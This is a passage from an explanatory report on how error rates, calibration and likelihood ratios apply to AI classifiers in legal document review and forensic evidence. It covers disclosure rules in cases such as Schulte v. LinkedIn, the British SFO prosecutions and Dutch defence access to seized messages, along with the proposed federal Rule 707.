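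If they do find some and use them to improve the classifier, they need a fresh sample to test the new version, because reusing the old sample would make the classifier look better than it is. The proofs also assume that whoever labels the sample is always right, but labelers in legal work often make mistakes.

### How well language models review documents

The American law firm Redgrave published one of the most detailed recent tests in June 2026. It compared two tools from the software company Relativity on 45,004 documents from a public archive about the opioid manufacturer Mallinckrodt. One tool, aiR for Review, is a prompted classifier. The other uses active learning, so it learns from reviewers' decisions as they work and chooses what they read next. A document was relevant only if it bore on whether Mallinckrodt had obeyed federal rules on drug marketing and controlled substances. An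 expert who hadn't seen either tool's results labelled a random sample of 1,000 documents and found 73 relevant.

The elusion and hours in the table come from *Results Are In*, a summary on Relativity's website by Keeling, who co-wrote the study. The intervals come from a reanalysis by Cormack and Grossman (2026) in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*.

| | Prompted classifier | Active learning with 24 reviewers |
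|---|---|---|
| Recall (95% interval) | 87.7% (77.9–94.2%) | 64.4% (52.3–75.3%) |
| Precision (95% interval) | 28.6% (22.8–35.0%) | 39.2% (30.4–48.4%) |
| Elusion | 1% | 3% |
| Lawyers' time | 18 hours | 1,123 hours |

Cormack and Grossman object that the two processes did different jobs. Reviewers could reject the documents that active learning proposed, but nobody checked the ones the language model flagged. If reviewers have the final say in both cases, recall is 59.5% for the language model and 64% for active learning. If they have it in neither, recall is 88% for the language model and 97.2% for active learning.

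The last figure is less impressive than it looks because it counts all 34,409 documents that the older tool had put in front of reviewers. That is about three quarters of the collection, so the tool's precision would be only about 9%. A fairer comparison is with Cormack and Grossman's own method, which learned from 2,000 of the reviewers' decisions and roughly matched the language model at both of its possible settings. Cormack and Grossman have an interest in that result, and it comes from a single lawsuit, but it suggests that the choice between a language model and an older classifier mattered less than the headline figures imply.

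Reviewers caused most of the misses in the active-learning process. Of the 73 relevant documents in the sample, the software put forward 71 and the reviewers accepted 47, rejecting 24 that the expert considered relevant. Yet the team's own quality check had reported a recall of 100%. Cameron, in *Gen AI TAR*, explains that the standard check samples what the process has set aside and can't detect a relevant document that a reviewer read and wrongly rejected. In the invented lawsuit above, reviewers who wrongly rejected a third of the 36,000 relevant documents would reduce the recall of the whole process to 60%, while the classifier's elusion stayed at 0.10%. A correct figure for the software alone can therefore be a poor guide to what the other side receives.

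The expert's labels weren't certain either. When the researchers showed the expert the language model's reasons for 151 documents on which the expert and the model disagreed, the expert changed ten labels to "relevant". Cameron points out that nobody tested whether the model's reasons could also have led the expert to withdraw a "relevant" label, and that no second expert judged whether the ten changes were improvements.

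Cormack and Grossman measure disagreement by overlap, the number of documents that two people both call relevant divided by the number that at least one of them calls relevant. The overlap between the expert and the reviewers was 0.32. Earlier studies found overlaps of 0.16 to 0.35 between different professional reviewers, and 0.60 to 0.81 when one expert labelled the same documents twice. The reviewers had accepted only 66% of the documents that the expert called relevant, so a classifier that copied the reviewers perfectly would have a measured recall of 66% against the expert's labels.

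Results also vary widely between lawsuits. *Prompting Change with GenAI in Large-Scale Document Review*, by Keeling, Mangum and colleagues, reports a test of the same Relativity product on 1,600 documents from a client's earlier case. Recall was 83.9%, close to the Redgrave result, but precision was 84.7%, almost three times the Redgrave figure. Keeling attributes the low precision in the Redgrave study to the rarity of relevant documents, which made up about 7% of the collection. Rarity can't be the whole reason, because Cormack and Grossman cite tests from 2009 in which at most 1.5% of the emails were relevant and older methods still reached a precision of 67% to 88%.

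Vendors' figures tend to be higher. Syllo, which sells a review system built on AI agents, announced in March 2025 an average estimated recall of 97.8% and precision of 79.7% over its last ten reviews. An estimate near 98% can have a wide confidence interval. ComplexDiscovery's *On a 100-document responsiveness test, model price did not predict accuracy* describes a small vendor test in which Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached a recall of 96.3%. The model found 26 of only 27 relevant documents, so the exact 95% interval runs from 81% to 99.9%. It flagged 58 documents in total, so fewer than half of its positive labels were correct.

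### Finding 250 threats in 25 million messages

Error rates are harder to interpret and measure for rare categories. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that 25 million seized messages include 250 real threats, and that a classifier flags 90% of the threats (its recall) and 0.1% of the harmless messages (its false-alarm rate).

true alarms = 0.90 × 250 = 225

false alarms = 0.001 × 24,999,750 ≈ 25,000

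Only about one in 112 flagged messages is a threat, a precision of 0.9%. Officers would need 420 hours to read them all at a minute per message, which a police force might accept to find 225 threats. The same precision would be disastrous if a flag counted against the sender without anyone reading the message.

Accuracy, the share of all messages that the classifier labels correctly, is 99.9% here. A program that labeled every message harmless would have a higher accuracy, 99.999%.

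Sampling the discarded messages hardly helps, because only 25 of almost 25 million are threats. A random sample of 3,000 would probably contain none, even if the classifier had missed all 250 threats. To be 95% sure that it had missed fewer than 25, officers would have to read about 2.8 million discarded messages and find no threats.

A practical alternative is to collect threats that the police know about from other sources, such as informants or past attacks, and count how many the classifier flags. If it flags 90 out of 100, the exact 95% confidence interval for recall is 82% to 95%. However, this estimate covers only threats that came to light in some other way. If officers found most of them by searching for words like "sleep", and the classifier learned from sentences containing the same words, the estimate will be too high for threats that use different words.

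### Calibration

Recall and precision describe a classifier at one threshold, while calibration concerns the scores themselves. *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification* (Barlow, Nini and Manino, 2026) explains calibration with weather forecasts. A forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. If it rains on only 60% of those days, the forecasts are too high.

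To check a threat classifier, an auditor can draw 200 random messages with scores near 0.7 and have officers label them. If 140 are threats, the scores in that range are about right, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 63% to 76%. The auditor then repeats this for other ranges.

The result holds only where threats are about as common as they were in the test. Suppose developers calibrated a classifier on a set of sentences in which half were threats, and nine in ten sentences that scored 0.9 were threats. A score of 0.9 is then nine times as common among threats as among harmless sentences. In the search example, harmless messages outnumber threats by 100,000 to 1. If nothing else differs, the odds that a message with this score is a threat are 9 to 100,000, or about one in 11,000.

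### Likelihood ratios

The factor of nine in this calculation is a likelihood ratio. Forensic scientists use such ratios to express the strength of evidence, including in forensic text comparison, where the question is usually whether a suspect wrote a disputed text. The formula is

LR = P(E | H_p) / P(E | H_d)

Here *E* is the evidence, such as the similarity between the disputed text and texts the suspect is known to have written. *H_p* is the prosecution's hypothesis that the suspect wrote it, and *H_d* is the defence's hypothesis that someone else did. A ratio of 1,000 means that the evidence is a thousand times more probable if the suspect is the author. It doesn't mean that the odds are 1,000 to 1 that the suspect is the author. Those also depend on everything else in the case:

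posterior odds = prior odds × LR

If phone records leave 10,000 equally likely authors, the prior odds are 1 to 9,999, and a likelihood ratio of 1,000 raises the probability that the suspect wrote the text to about 9%. If only two people had access to the phone, the same ratio raises it to 99.9%. The examiner uses knowledge of language to supply the ratio, and the court judges the prior odds from the evidence about the phone. In *Fusing Stylometric and Embedding Systems to Estimate Authorship Likelihood Ratios in Japanese*, Ghatpande, Tsuge and colleagues (2026) say that an examiner who simply declares that the suspect wrote the text goes beyond the role of an expert.

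Ghatpande and colleagues show how to get such ratios from a neural network. They took two blog posts by each of 2,287 Japanese authors, cut to about 1,000 characters. They fine-tuned two versions of RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, to turn each post into a vector, and used the cosine of the angle between two vectors as a similarity score *s*. This score is not a likelihood ratio. To convert it, they fitted a logistic regression to pairs of posts whose authorship they knew:

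log LR = α + β · s

They then tested the ratios on posts by other authors. The standard measure is the log-likelihood-ratio cost:

C_llr = ½ · [ mean of log₂(1 + 1/LR) over same-author pairs + mean of log₂(1 + LR) over different-author pairs ]

A system that always reports a ratio of 1 gives the court no information and has a cost of 1. For a same-author pair, a ratio of 100 adds only 0.014 to the sum in the first mean, but a ratio of 1/100 adds 6.7, so the measure penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Recall and precision would not reflect this difference in degree. *Grammar as a Behavioral Biometric* (2024) points out that a ratio of 1,000 for a same-author pair is better than a ratio of 100, although a simple count of correct answers does not distinguish them.

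The network that reads words had a cost of 0.39, and the one that reads single characters had 0.54. Combining both with three sets of countable features, such as the use of commas, lowered the cost to 0.32. The combined system's most misleading ratio for two different authors was about 65 in favour of a single author. Barlow and colleagues say there is no agreed value at which a cost is good enough for court.

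The combined system also gave one same-author pair a ratio of about 10^28, which is larger than usual even for DNA. Ghatpande and colleagues call this implausible and suspect that the countable features, rather than the networks, produced it. The system was well calibrated on average, but that didn't guarantee a sensible ratio in every case. No collection of texts is large enough to confirm a ratio of that size.

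### Other slang, other people

Validation requires texts that resemble those in the case, and such texts are scarce for threats. Barlow and colleagues note that experts must decide for themselves which texts are similar enough, and that opposing experts can dispute the choice. They propose two corrections that turn the scores of one grammar-based method into likelihood ratios without a separate calibration model. The better correction beat logistic regression in about 45% of their tests on 15 collections of texts. The corrections remove the need for calibration data, but an expert would still need texts similar to those in the case to show that the ratios are right.

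If the experts overlook a difference between the test texts and the case, the test won't reveal it. Durán and colleagues describe this problem in voice comparison, where a system can pass validation and still overstate or understate the evidence if the calibration and validation recordings both lack some condition of the case. Text has many such conditions. Van der Bliek (2024), in *Assessing the interpretability of word-based authorship verification methods for forensic applications*, warns that results for texts on the same topic or in the same genre often don't carry over to other texts. The neural detector of AI-written text in the previous section had the same problem with unfamiliar texts.

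Suppose a threat classifier finds 90% of threats in the slang it learned from but only 40% of those in newer slang. If half of the threats in the next investigation use the newer slang, its recall will be 65%. Precision can change even if the classifier works as well as before. If the 25 million messages contained 2,500 threats instead of 250, precision would rise from 0.9% to about 8%.

Developers can get a more realistic estimate of the error rate by setting aside a whole investigation for testing instead of a random tenth of all messages. The test then involves a gang, nicknames and perhaps a dialect that the classifier hasn't seen. Testing on several investigations in turn also shows how much the error rate varies between them, which is more useful to an officer starting a new case than the average. But past investigations don't contain future slang, so the police have to repeat the test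 as the language changes.

An overall error rate can also hide errors that fall mostly on one group. In the search example, suppose that 5% of the harmless messages are in a dialect, and that the classifier wrongly flags 1% of these and 0.053% of the others. The overall false-alarm rate is still 0.1%, but messages in the dialect account for half of the 25,000 false alarms, and a harmless message in the dialect is 19 times as likely to be flagged as any other. The Justice Speakers Institute therefore asks for error rates broken down by group, and for validation by someone other than the developer on a population comparable to the defendant's. Such a breakdown takes more labelling. If an auditor samples 3,000 messages at random, only about 150 will be in the dialect, so the auditor has to sample the dialect's speakers separately.

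### The grounds for a single result

A classifier's error rate can differ between groups of messages, just as it can between groups of people. Suppose a classifier flags 1,000 messages, of which 600 are threats. It flagged 200 of them because they contain a gang member's nickname, and only 10 of these are threats. The precision is 60% overall, but 5% for the messages with the nickname and 74% for the rest. For a defendant whose message contains the nickname, the 60% figure, although correct overall, greatly overstates the chance that the message is a threat.

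An expert who suspects the nickname can work out the lower figure by labelling those 200 messages. An expert who doesn't suspect it has no reason to separate them from the others. Word scores, internal features and written reasons can each lead an expert to suspect the nickname.

A low error rate doesn't show that a classifier relies on proper grounds, as the model that predicted tribunal decisions from leaked clues illustrates. If a police classifier is accurate partly because it reacts to ethnic names that are common in one gang, measuring its errors more precisely will only confirm that it is accurate. Testing it with the names swapped could reveal the problem.

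## What the other side may learn about a tool used to search documents

Error rates protect people from a faulty classifier only if someone outside the organisation that runs it can see the rates. The other side usually can't measure them itself, so what it learns about the tool depends on rules of procedure, which differ between civil lawsuits and criminal trials.

### Technology-assisted review in American lawsuits

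In an American lawsuit, each side asks the other for documents on particular subjects. The side that receives a request searches its own files and hands over the documents that fall within the request, called responsive documents. Courts have accepted technology-assisted review for this work since 2012, when Andrew Peck, then a federal magistrate judge in New York, approved it in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe*. In *Court greenlights generative AI for document review*, Peck (2026) recalls that the approval covered suitable cases with many documents, provided the lawyers had a reasonable process with quality control and kept the effort proportionate to the dispute. In later opinions, Peck left the choice of method to the searching side.

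A lawyer has to sign that a reasonable inquiry supports the response, though no rule requires the lawyer to read every document. If a classifier has reviewed most of the documents, the lawyer is vouching for the instructions, samples and tests used in that review, which the other side usually doesn't see.

### Schulte v. LinkedIn

In *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, a federal court in Northern California applied these rules to a prompted classifier. The plaintiffs, LinkedIn Premium subscribers, accuse the company of monopolising its market. ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn's Relativity aiR workflow as TAR* gives the chronology. On 15 May 2026, LinkedIn told the plaintiffs that it would run 25 search strings over the files of 19 people and filter the results with Relativity aiR, the product from the Redgrave test in the previous section. The plaintiffs asked for more information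 eight days later. LinkedIn answered that it had used no training set, that aiR was making the final decisions on responsiveness, and that people were checking samples from each category of decision. The tool had 204,444 documents to classify.

The plaintiffs asked the court to forbid the search strings, to make LinkedIn run aiR over all the files of all 19 people, and to make it disclose elusion estimates, error rates and the number of people checking the tool. Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused all three requests in a 12-page order signed on 30 June 2026.

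The plaintiffs had argued that the strings would keep responsive documents from reaching the tool, but they had never identified a particular string as too narrow. The judge gave both sides 21 days to discuss better strings. Searching everything would also have been expensive, because two people's files alone came to about 800 gigabytes and the full set to several terabytes.

Toal, Chepiga and Gotler (2026), in *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles*, give two reasons for refusing the figures. First, an earlier order in the case required each side to disclose only that it intended to use technology-assisted review, and LinkedIn had done so. Second, the plaintiffs were asking for "discovery on discovery", or information about how the other side searched rather than about the dispute. Courts in that district allow this only if the requesting side shows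 a specific deficiency in what it received. The plaintiffs had pointed only to the number of documents, which the judge found insufficient.

Peck calls this the first federal decision to accept generative AI for final decisions on responsiveness, but the plaintiffs never challenged that use and the judge didn't examine it. The order doesn't bind other courts, and it contains no finding that aiR works well. Earlier, in December 2025, Britain's Competition Appeal Tribunal took a narrower position in *Gormsen v Meta*. It neither required nor banned AI, and regarded it as generally acceptable where it assists human reviewers under rigorous checks.

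### Showing a deficiency without the figures

The second ground requires the plaintiffs to show that documents are missing before they can see the figures they need to find out whether any are. ComplexDiscovery notes that only the producing side holds the data needed to measure elusion.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that aiR discarded 180,000 of the 204,444 documents and that 1% of these were responsive, the same elusion as in the Redgrave test. The plaintiffs would then be missing 1,800 responsive documents. If the other 24,444 documents included 20,000 responsive ones, recall would be 92%, but if they included only 5,000, it would be 74%. The plaintiffs could estimate how many of the 24,444 were responsive by reading a sample of what they received, but they have no way to estimate what share of the discarded documents was responsive.

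They can look for gaps in other ways. ComplexDiscovery suggests comparing the documents with other sources, checking for people whose files are absent, and noting broken email threads. A reply without the email it answers is a specific deficiency. But these checks are better at finding scattered omissions than systematic ones. If a tool missed every message that used a project's code name, an email and its reply would both be absent, and the remaining threads would look complete.

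Demanding a specific criticism from plaintiffs is more reasonable for search strings than for a language model. A plaintiff can read 25 strings, notice that none contains the word "pricing", and ask for it to be added. A language model has no such list to read, so without its instructions or error rates, plaintiffs have little to criticise.

Running aiR over several terabytes would have been expensive, so LinkedIn had a good reason not to do it. But cost is a weak reason for withholding how many responsive documents its reviewers found among the discarded ones. They were already checking samples from each category, so reporting the number would probably have taken little extra work.

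There are better arguments for the judge's decision. Arnold & Porter's *Court Declines to Give Generative AI Review Special Scrutiny* (2026) notes that the rule about specific deficiencies applies whatever the method of review. The rule therefore also protects companies that rely on human reviewers, who caused most of active learning's misses in the Redgrave test. If only users of language models had to disclose their error rates, a company could avoid disclosure by returning to a method that may miss more. Disclosed figures would also start new disputes about the sample's size and who labelled it. These arguments support treating all methods alike, which a court could also do by asking every producing side to report on a sample of what it discarded.

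Even an elusion estimate for aiR would have covered only the second step of LinkedIn's search. If the search strings let through 80% of the responsive documents and aiR found 90% of those, the plaintiffs would receive 72%. A sample from the 204,444 documents can't be used to estimate how many responsive documents the strings missed, because the missed documents were never in that set.

Parties can avoid the problem by agreeing on the figures before the search begins. ACEDS's *You Can't Compel What You Didn't Negotiate* (2026) contrasts the LinkedIn case with *James v. Cerebras Systems*, in which both sides accepted a protocol that treats review by generative AI as a separate category. A criminal defendant rarely has this chance, because the police may have finished searching before they make an arrest.

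### The British disclosure reforms

In England and Wales, prosecutors must give the defence, without being asked, any material that could reasonably undermine their case or help the defendant's. Police officers first decide what is relevant and list what they don't expect to use in court, known as unused material. A prosecutor then decides which items to disclose, and a message that would help the defence can be missed at either step.

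Officers can't read everything. *Paint by Numbers, Disclosure by Algorithm* (Eddison-Cook, 2026) quotes a government estimate that the average fraud case contains more than four million documents. Reading them at one minute each would take one person about 67,000 hours, or nearly 40 years of full-time work.

In July 2026, the British government responded to two reviews of the system, by the barrister Jonathan Fisher and the retired judge Brian Leveson. The table summarises five of the answers in the Home Office's *Modernising the Criminal Disclosure Regime* (2026).

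| Recommendation | Proposal | Government's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher 2 | A protocol across agencies for the ethical use of AI in analysis and disclosure | Agreed. It will cover testing, record-keeping, accuracy, security, explainability and bias |
| Fisher 7 | A code of practice that allows technology to help find and review material, with no duty to read every item | Agreed |
| Fisher 23 | The defence gets the prosecution's disclosure plan at least seven days before the plea hearing | No commitment yet. The government favours a pilot, subject to other court reforms |
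| Fisher 24 | The plan describes the technology and its quality checks, and an officer certifies its correct configuration and competent operation | Accepted in principle, but with assurance by the whole organisation instead of an officer's certificate |
| Leveson 87 | The defence may propose search terms for unused material and see the results, subject to a judge's decision | Accepted in principle, with the details still open |

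The government made its firmest commitment on Recommendation 7, which lets the police leave items unread. Eddison-Cook, a solicitor at a firm that does defence work, describes this as the first official approval for identifying material without any human review. The Home Office insists that technology is an aid and doesn't replace professional judgement. Both descriptions are partly right, because officers can use their judgement on the messages a tool puts forward but not on those it sets aside and nobody opens. The government's response sets no maximum error rate and doesn't require anyone to sample the items the tool sets aside, although the future protocol could do both.

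The protocol is also supposed to cover explainability, which the response doesn't define. A vendor could claim to meet this requirement by having the tool write a reason for every item it flags. Those reasons would help officers read faster, but a defendant needs to know about the items the tool didn't flag.

Fisher proposed that, in the largest cases, prosecutors also give the court full details of how they had configured and used their software, and the judge could order more. At a special hearing, the judge would then decide what information about the tool the defence should get, and possibly what access to it. This would go well beyond what the plaintiffs obtained in *Schulte*, but the government has committed only to exploring a pilot.

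Eddison-Cook asks what a defence team can request if it suspects an omission, "and from whom?" The government plans a forum where defence lawyers and judges can discuss such tools with police and prosecutors. Eddison-Cook welcomes the plan but says it lacks independent technical expertise. One option in the article is a joint expert who would explain to the court how the prosecution had used its tools, without reviewing the material again. This expert could find a badly written instruction, but would have to read a sample of the discarded items to estimate how much the tool missed.

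### The missing items in the London Mining case

A recent British case shows that an unnoticed omission can have serious consequences. In 2023, the Serious Fraud Office (SFO), which prosecutes major economic crime, charged two former executives of the company London Mining and a consultant over alleged bribes in Sierra Leone. In late November 2025, about four months before the trial, the SFO discovered that its old document software, Autonomy, had failed to process some container files, such as zipped folders and mailbox archives. Shahid reports in the Law Society Gazette (2026) that the software missed more than 40 of these files, which held 600,000 items. According to Spotlight on Corruption's *Collapse of major bribery prosecution triggers review of disclosure* (2026), the SFO had to review 19,000 of these items for disclosure.

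The court cancelled the trial date in December. The SFO dropped the case on 12 February 2026, ten years after opening the investigation. The same day, the Serious Fraud Office (2026) announced that the fault might have affected about 20 cases. It had resolved one of them without finding any missed material.

The software was one of several reasons the prosecution collapsed. The Serious Fraud Office's *London Mining Plc* (2024), a case page updated when the prosecution ended, cites long delays, difficulty obtaining and reviewing material, and problems with witness evidence. Defence lawyers called these reasons vague and made allegations about how the SFO had gathered its evidence. Spotlight on Corruption's *Uncomfortable scrutiny in London Mining is an opportunity to learn lessons* (2026) reports that a judge rejected their claim for legal costs in June and could not resolve the allegations.

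This omission occurred because the software failed to unpack the files, not because of a neural classifier. Nobody could search or classify the files' contents, so a sample of discarded documents would not have revealed the problem, but comparing the files loaded with the files successfully unpacked could have. A classifier's omissions are harder to notice. If it gives a helpful message a score of 0.02, no technical error has occurred and every count of files will match.

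### A search setting from 2009

The SFO's prosecution of former executives of the security company G4S had exposed another fault in Autonomy. Houssemayne du Boulay, a lawyer who represented defendants in both cases, explains it in the same magazine. When the SFO set up the software in 2009, it chose a setting that attached some punctuation marks to the word before them. A search for "bribe" therefore didn't find the sentence "I have paid a bribe.", because the software had stored the last word with its full stop. As a result, the SFO initially missed an important document that supported the defence.

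The certificate in Fisher's Recommendation 24 was meant to cover a tool's configuration, which is what went wrong here, but it might not have prevented the mistake. Some of the SFO's software staff apparently knew about the setting, but either they didn't tell the people designing the searches or they didn't appreciate its consequences. Having to sign a certificate might have led an officer to ask them about it, but the officer could also have signed without asking.

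The government's preference for checking the whole organisation makes some sense, since a bad setting affects every case. But the SFO had passed such a check. Spotlight on Corruption quotes inspectors who found in April 2024 that it had a "robust system with sufficient checks". By then the container files had been unprocessed for years. Shahid reports that the SFO also lacks the external accreditation that a mandatory forensic code requires, though it says it is working towards this. The G4S and London Mining cases suggest that an organisation needs to check both the system in general and what it did with the files in a particular case.

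The punctuation fault also affects how much Leveson's Recommendation 87 could achieve, because a defence team that has to search with the prosecution's software is exposed to that software's faults. The SFO had invited the G4S defence team to propose search terms but had not mentioned the setting, and at first those searches failed in the same way.

The definition of "unused material" creates a second difficulty. The Home Office defines it as material that the police have kept as relevant but don't expect to use as evidence. Under Recommendation 7, a tool may help to decide what is relevant. If courts read the definition strictly, a search of the unused material would leave out everything the police had set aside as irrelevant based on the tool's output. Those are the items the defence would most need to search. The government says it has yet to work out how defence searches would operate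 alongside AI tools.

### Defence lawyers who search for themselves

Dutch defence lawyers have long faced the same circular problem as the plaintiffs in *Schulte*. In *Verdedigen in tijden van digitale bewijsvoering*, a 2018 essay, the lawyer Desiree de Jonge explains that the defence must show that material is plausibly relevant before getting access to it, which is almost impossible without having seen it. De Jonge and Janssen (2021), in *Eindelijk toegang tot datasets*, call the case file a selection from a selection, because investigators use their own criteria to select a dataset from a phone network's seized messages and then include only some of those messages in their reports. In one large case, the dataset alone contained almost a million messages.

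De Jonge and Janssen cite *Natunen v. Finland* (2009), in which the European Court of Human Rights rejected a procedure that left investigators to assess what might be relevant. The court rejected it even though Finnish law obliged the investigators to consider facts in the suspect's favour. The same concern arises when police officers train a classifier on their own judgements of relevance, though the case itself did not involve classifiers.

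In July 2021, a Dutch appeal court ordered prosecutors to give the defence the datasets in a trial over gangland killings, and software to search them. De Jonge and Janssen welcomed the order, but they are not neutral, because Janssen was a defence lawyer in the case. In other cases, lawyers often had to travel to the Netherlands Forensic Institute by appointment. They could search the data there on its Hansken platform, but they couldn't print or save anything or bring a client who was in custody.

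Dutch defence lawyers used to have to visit a police station to search messages in Hansken, and the police could log their searches, according to Computer Weekly's *Forensic Institute provides Hansken viewing method for Dutch lawyers*. Remote access began in 2023. At the lawyers' request, the system keeps no record of their searches, so the police, the prosecutors and the Netherlands Forensic Institute (NFI) can't see what the defence is looking for. Lawyers still can't save, print or copy the messages. The Hansken team expected them to use remote access in about a hundred cases in the first year. The NFI introduced it as a provisional arrangement, and in April 2025 the institute was still offering lawyers and judges a separate Hansken environment.

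Independent access can turn up a message that no explanation method would have revealed. Suppose a suspect says that a friend nicknamed "Kip" picked them up at a petrol station on the evening of a shooting. Kip's message, "I'm at the pump", got a threat score of 0.02, and no officer opened it. An attribution or a written reason can explain that score, but only after somebody has picked out the message. A lawyer who knows the nickname and the date can find it in minutes, and a judge can then read it as evidence without anyone explaining the score.

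The search draws on knowledge that the police and their classifier may not have. De Jonge and Janssen point out that a suspect is sometimes far better than a lawyer at judging what a message means, so they object to rules that keep detained clients away from the data. A word search is also repeatable. Harm van Beek, one of Hansken's developers, tried putting a language model on top of the platform. According to Computer Weekly, Van Beek says that identical questions could produce different results and that current AI was not explainable enough for forensic reporting.

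The defence is still at a large disadvantage. A judge of the European Court of Human Rights observed in a partly dissenting opinion from 2019, quoted by De Jonge and Janssen, that prosecutors usually have more time, more analysts and a better knowledge of the material, even when the defence has substantial access. Dutch defence lawyers also search a copy of the police's dataset, so they can't find messages that the investigators' criteria left out.

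Both sides also depend on the same software to unpack the data. The Nederlands Forensisch Instituut's *Forensische waarborgen in Hansken* (2025) explains that Hansken passes each item through dozens of programs and that errors are to be expected among millions of items. Hansken records which programs processed each item and which failed, so somebody who checks those records could notice an unopened archive like those in the London Mining case.

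Searching can't measure a classifier's error rate. A lawyer who finds three missed messages doesn't know how many others the classifier missed, and finding none doesn't show that it missed nothing. But three missed messages are a specific deficiency of the kind the court in *Schulte* required, and the lawyer can find them without seeing any of the police's figures.

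## Classifier output as evidence in court

A party may offer a classifier's score as proof, for instance that a suspect wrote an anonymous letter or that an ambiguous message was a threat. The court then has to decide whether a jury may hear the result. Once a lawyer has found a missed message, its score no longer matters because a judge can read the message itself.

A program for authorship can be tested against the fact of who wrote the letter. A threat score from a model like the Dutch one predicts how police officers would have labelled the message, because the model learned from their labels. A prosecutor who offered a score of 0.93 as proof would in effect be offering the pooled opinion of officers who had never seen this message and wouldn't appear in court. An officer who knows the gang's slang can give the same kind of opinion and answer questions about it.

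### Rule 702

Federal Rule of Evidence 702 governs expert testimony in American federal courts. Since an amendment in December 2023, its text has expressly required the party offering an expert to show that the testimony more likely than not meets four conditions. None of the conditions mentions explaining a computer's output, but some come closer to requiring it than others.

An expert's knowledge must help the jury. A court could exclude many threat scores on this ground without examining how the network works, since jurors can read "put a bullet in his head" and judge it for themselves. A comparison of writing styles is more likely to meet this requirement, because jurors have little experience comparing them.

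The testimony must also rest on sufficient facts or data. For authorship, this mainly means having enough text. A five-word message may contain little that a program tested on 1,000-character blog posts can use, whether or not anyone can explain the program's result.

The principles and methods must be reliable. This is about the method in general, and tests on texts with known answers can show it.

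Finally, the expert's opinion must reflect a reliable application of the method to the facts of the case. The expert can do much to establish this by showing that the examiner ran the right version, that the suspect really wrote the comparison texts, and that the disputed text resembles those used in the tests. But this condition also gives the other side its best chance to question the individual result. In an earlier example, 60% of the messages a classifier flagged were threats, but only 5% of those it flagged because of a nickname were. A defendant whose message contained the nickname could argue that the classifier doesn't work reliably on such messages, but the defence would first have to find out that the nickname affected the result.

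### The Daubert factors

Judges use five factors from the Supreme Court's decision in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993) to help assess reliability. In *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), the Court extended the approach to all expert testimony and stressed that the list is flexible.

*Testing.* The judge considers whether the technique can be tested and has been. Neural classifiers are easy to test, because an examiner can run one on thousands of texts in an afternoon without having to explain any individual result.

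*Peer review and publication.* Researchers have published many papers about BERT, but those papers don't review the version that a police force fine-tuned on its own data. Two versions with the same accuracy on one test can behave very differently on another, as the experiments with random seeds showed. This factor concerns scrutiny of the tool, not explanations of its output.

*The known or potential rate of error.* One overall rate is not enough. Suppose a program compares 1,000 pairs of texts by the same author and 1,000 pairs by different authors, and it misjudges 20 of the same-author pairs and 80 of the different-author pairs. Its overall error rate is 5%, but it wrongly attributes 8% of the different-author pairs to a single author. A defendant who denies writing a letter needs to know the second figure. Again, measuring these rates does not require anyone to explain how the program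 reached any particular result.

A laboratory can set standards for using a classifier by fixing the model version, the threshold and the minimum length of text in advance. A prompted classifier also needs a fixed prompt. If an examiner tried six wordings and kept the one that produced a match to the suspect, the published error rate would be a poor guide to the reliability of that result.

The factor of general acceptance among specialists doesn't mention explanation, but some forensic linguists refuse to accept a method because they can't explain its results. Their refusal matters even more in states such as New York, where general acceptance is still the main test for new scientific evidence.

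So an unexplained result can satisfy all five factors. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), the Supreme Court added that a judge may exclude an expert's opinion if only the expert's word connects it to the data. A neural network's output is somewhat different, because it is connected to the data by a calculation that anyone with the same files can repeat. Repeating the calculation confirms the number, but doesn't show that the number is a good reason to believe anything about the defendant.

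### The gap that Rule 707 was meant to close

All this applies when an expert testifies. In an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog as *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), the law professor Jeffrey Bellin points out that no evidence rule directly stops a police officer from telling a jury that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the perpetrator. The officer offers no expert opinion, so the conditions for expert testimony may not apply.

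In May 2025, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, the group of judges and lawyers that drafts the federal evidence rules, recommended publishing a new Rule 707 for comment (*Report to the Standing Committee*, 2025). Under the proposal, "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert would have to meet the standards of Rule 702 if those standards would apply to a witness giving the same information (National Law Review, *Decoding Proposed Rule 707*, 2025). The draft exempted simple scientific instruments.

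The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) describes two ways around Rule 702. A party can call a witness who merely "pressed the button" and does not know how the system works. Or it can submit the output with a certificate under Rule 902(13), which covers the record's authenticity but not the reliability of its content.

By the February 2026 deadline, the committee had received 59 written comments. Three supported the rule without reservation, 27 supported it with changes, and 27 opposed it. Most commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad, since it might cover emails or a plain copy of a phone's contents. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) argues that the text would probably encourage unreliable evidence. If a rule sets out how to offer AI output without an expert, more lawyers may try it. Andrea Roth,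 a Berkeley law professor who advised on the draft, replied in a letter quoted in Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* that "the status quo already allows this." Roth seems right on this point, because the draft would have added conditions to a practice that no rule clearly prevents.

Other critics objected to the link to Rule 702. A submission in the January hearing papers of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) argued that judges shouldn't have to adapt the vocabulary of human expert witnesses to models and algorithms. The committee's reporter, who prepares its drafts, answered that separate standards would create a new problem, because an expert who relied on an AI result would have to satisfy one set of rules for the opinion and another for the result.

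### The Justice Department and the public defenders

At the committee's meeting on 7 May 2026, Elizabeth Shapiro, speaking for the Justice Department, said it would prefer to have no Rule 707. The department believes that courts haven't yet faced the problem of parties offering AI conclusions without an expert, and that judges can already require an expert under Rule 611, which gives them control over how parties present evidence. Shapiro also worried that the rule would cover familiar technologies that now contain some AI.

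Nicole Owens, the federal public defender in Idaho, said defenders were already seeing this evidence in their cases. Owens distinguished a Cellebrite extraction that simply mirrors a phone from an AI tool that finds patterns or infers relationships in the extracted data. In Owens's view, only the AI tool does work that an expert would normally do. Roth made the same distinction and gave the example of software that infers who a suspect's key contact is.

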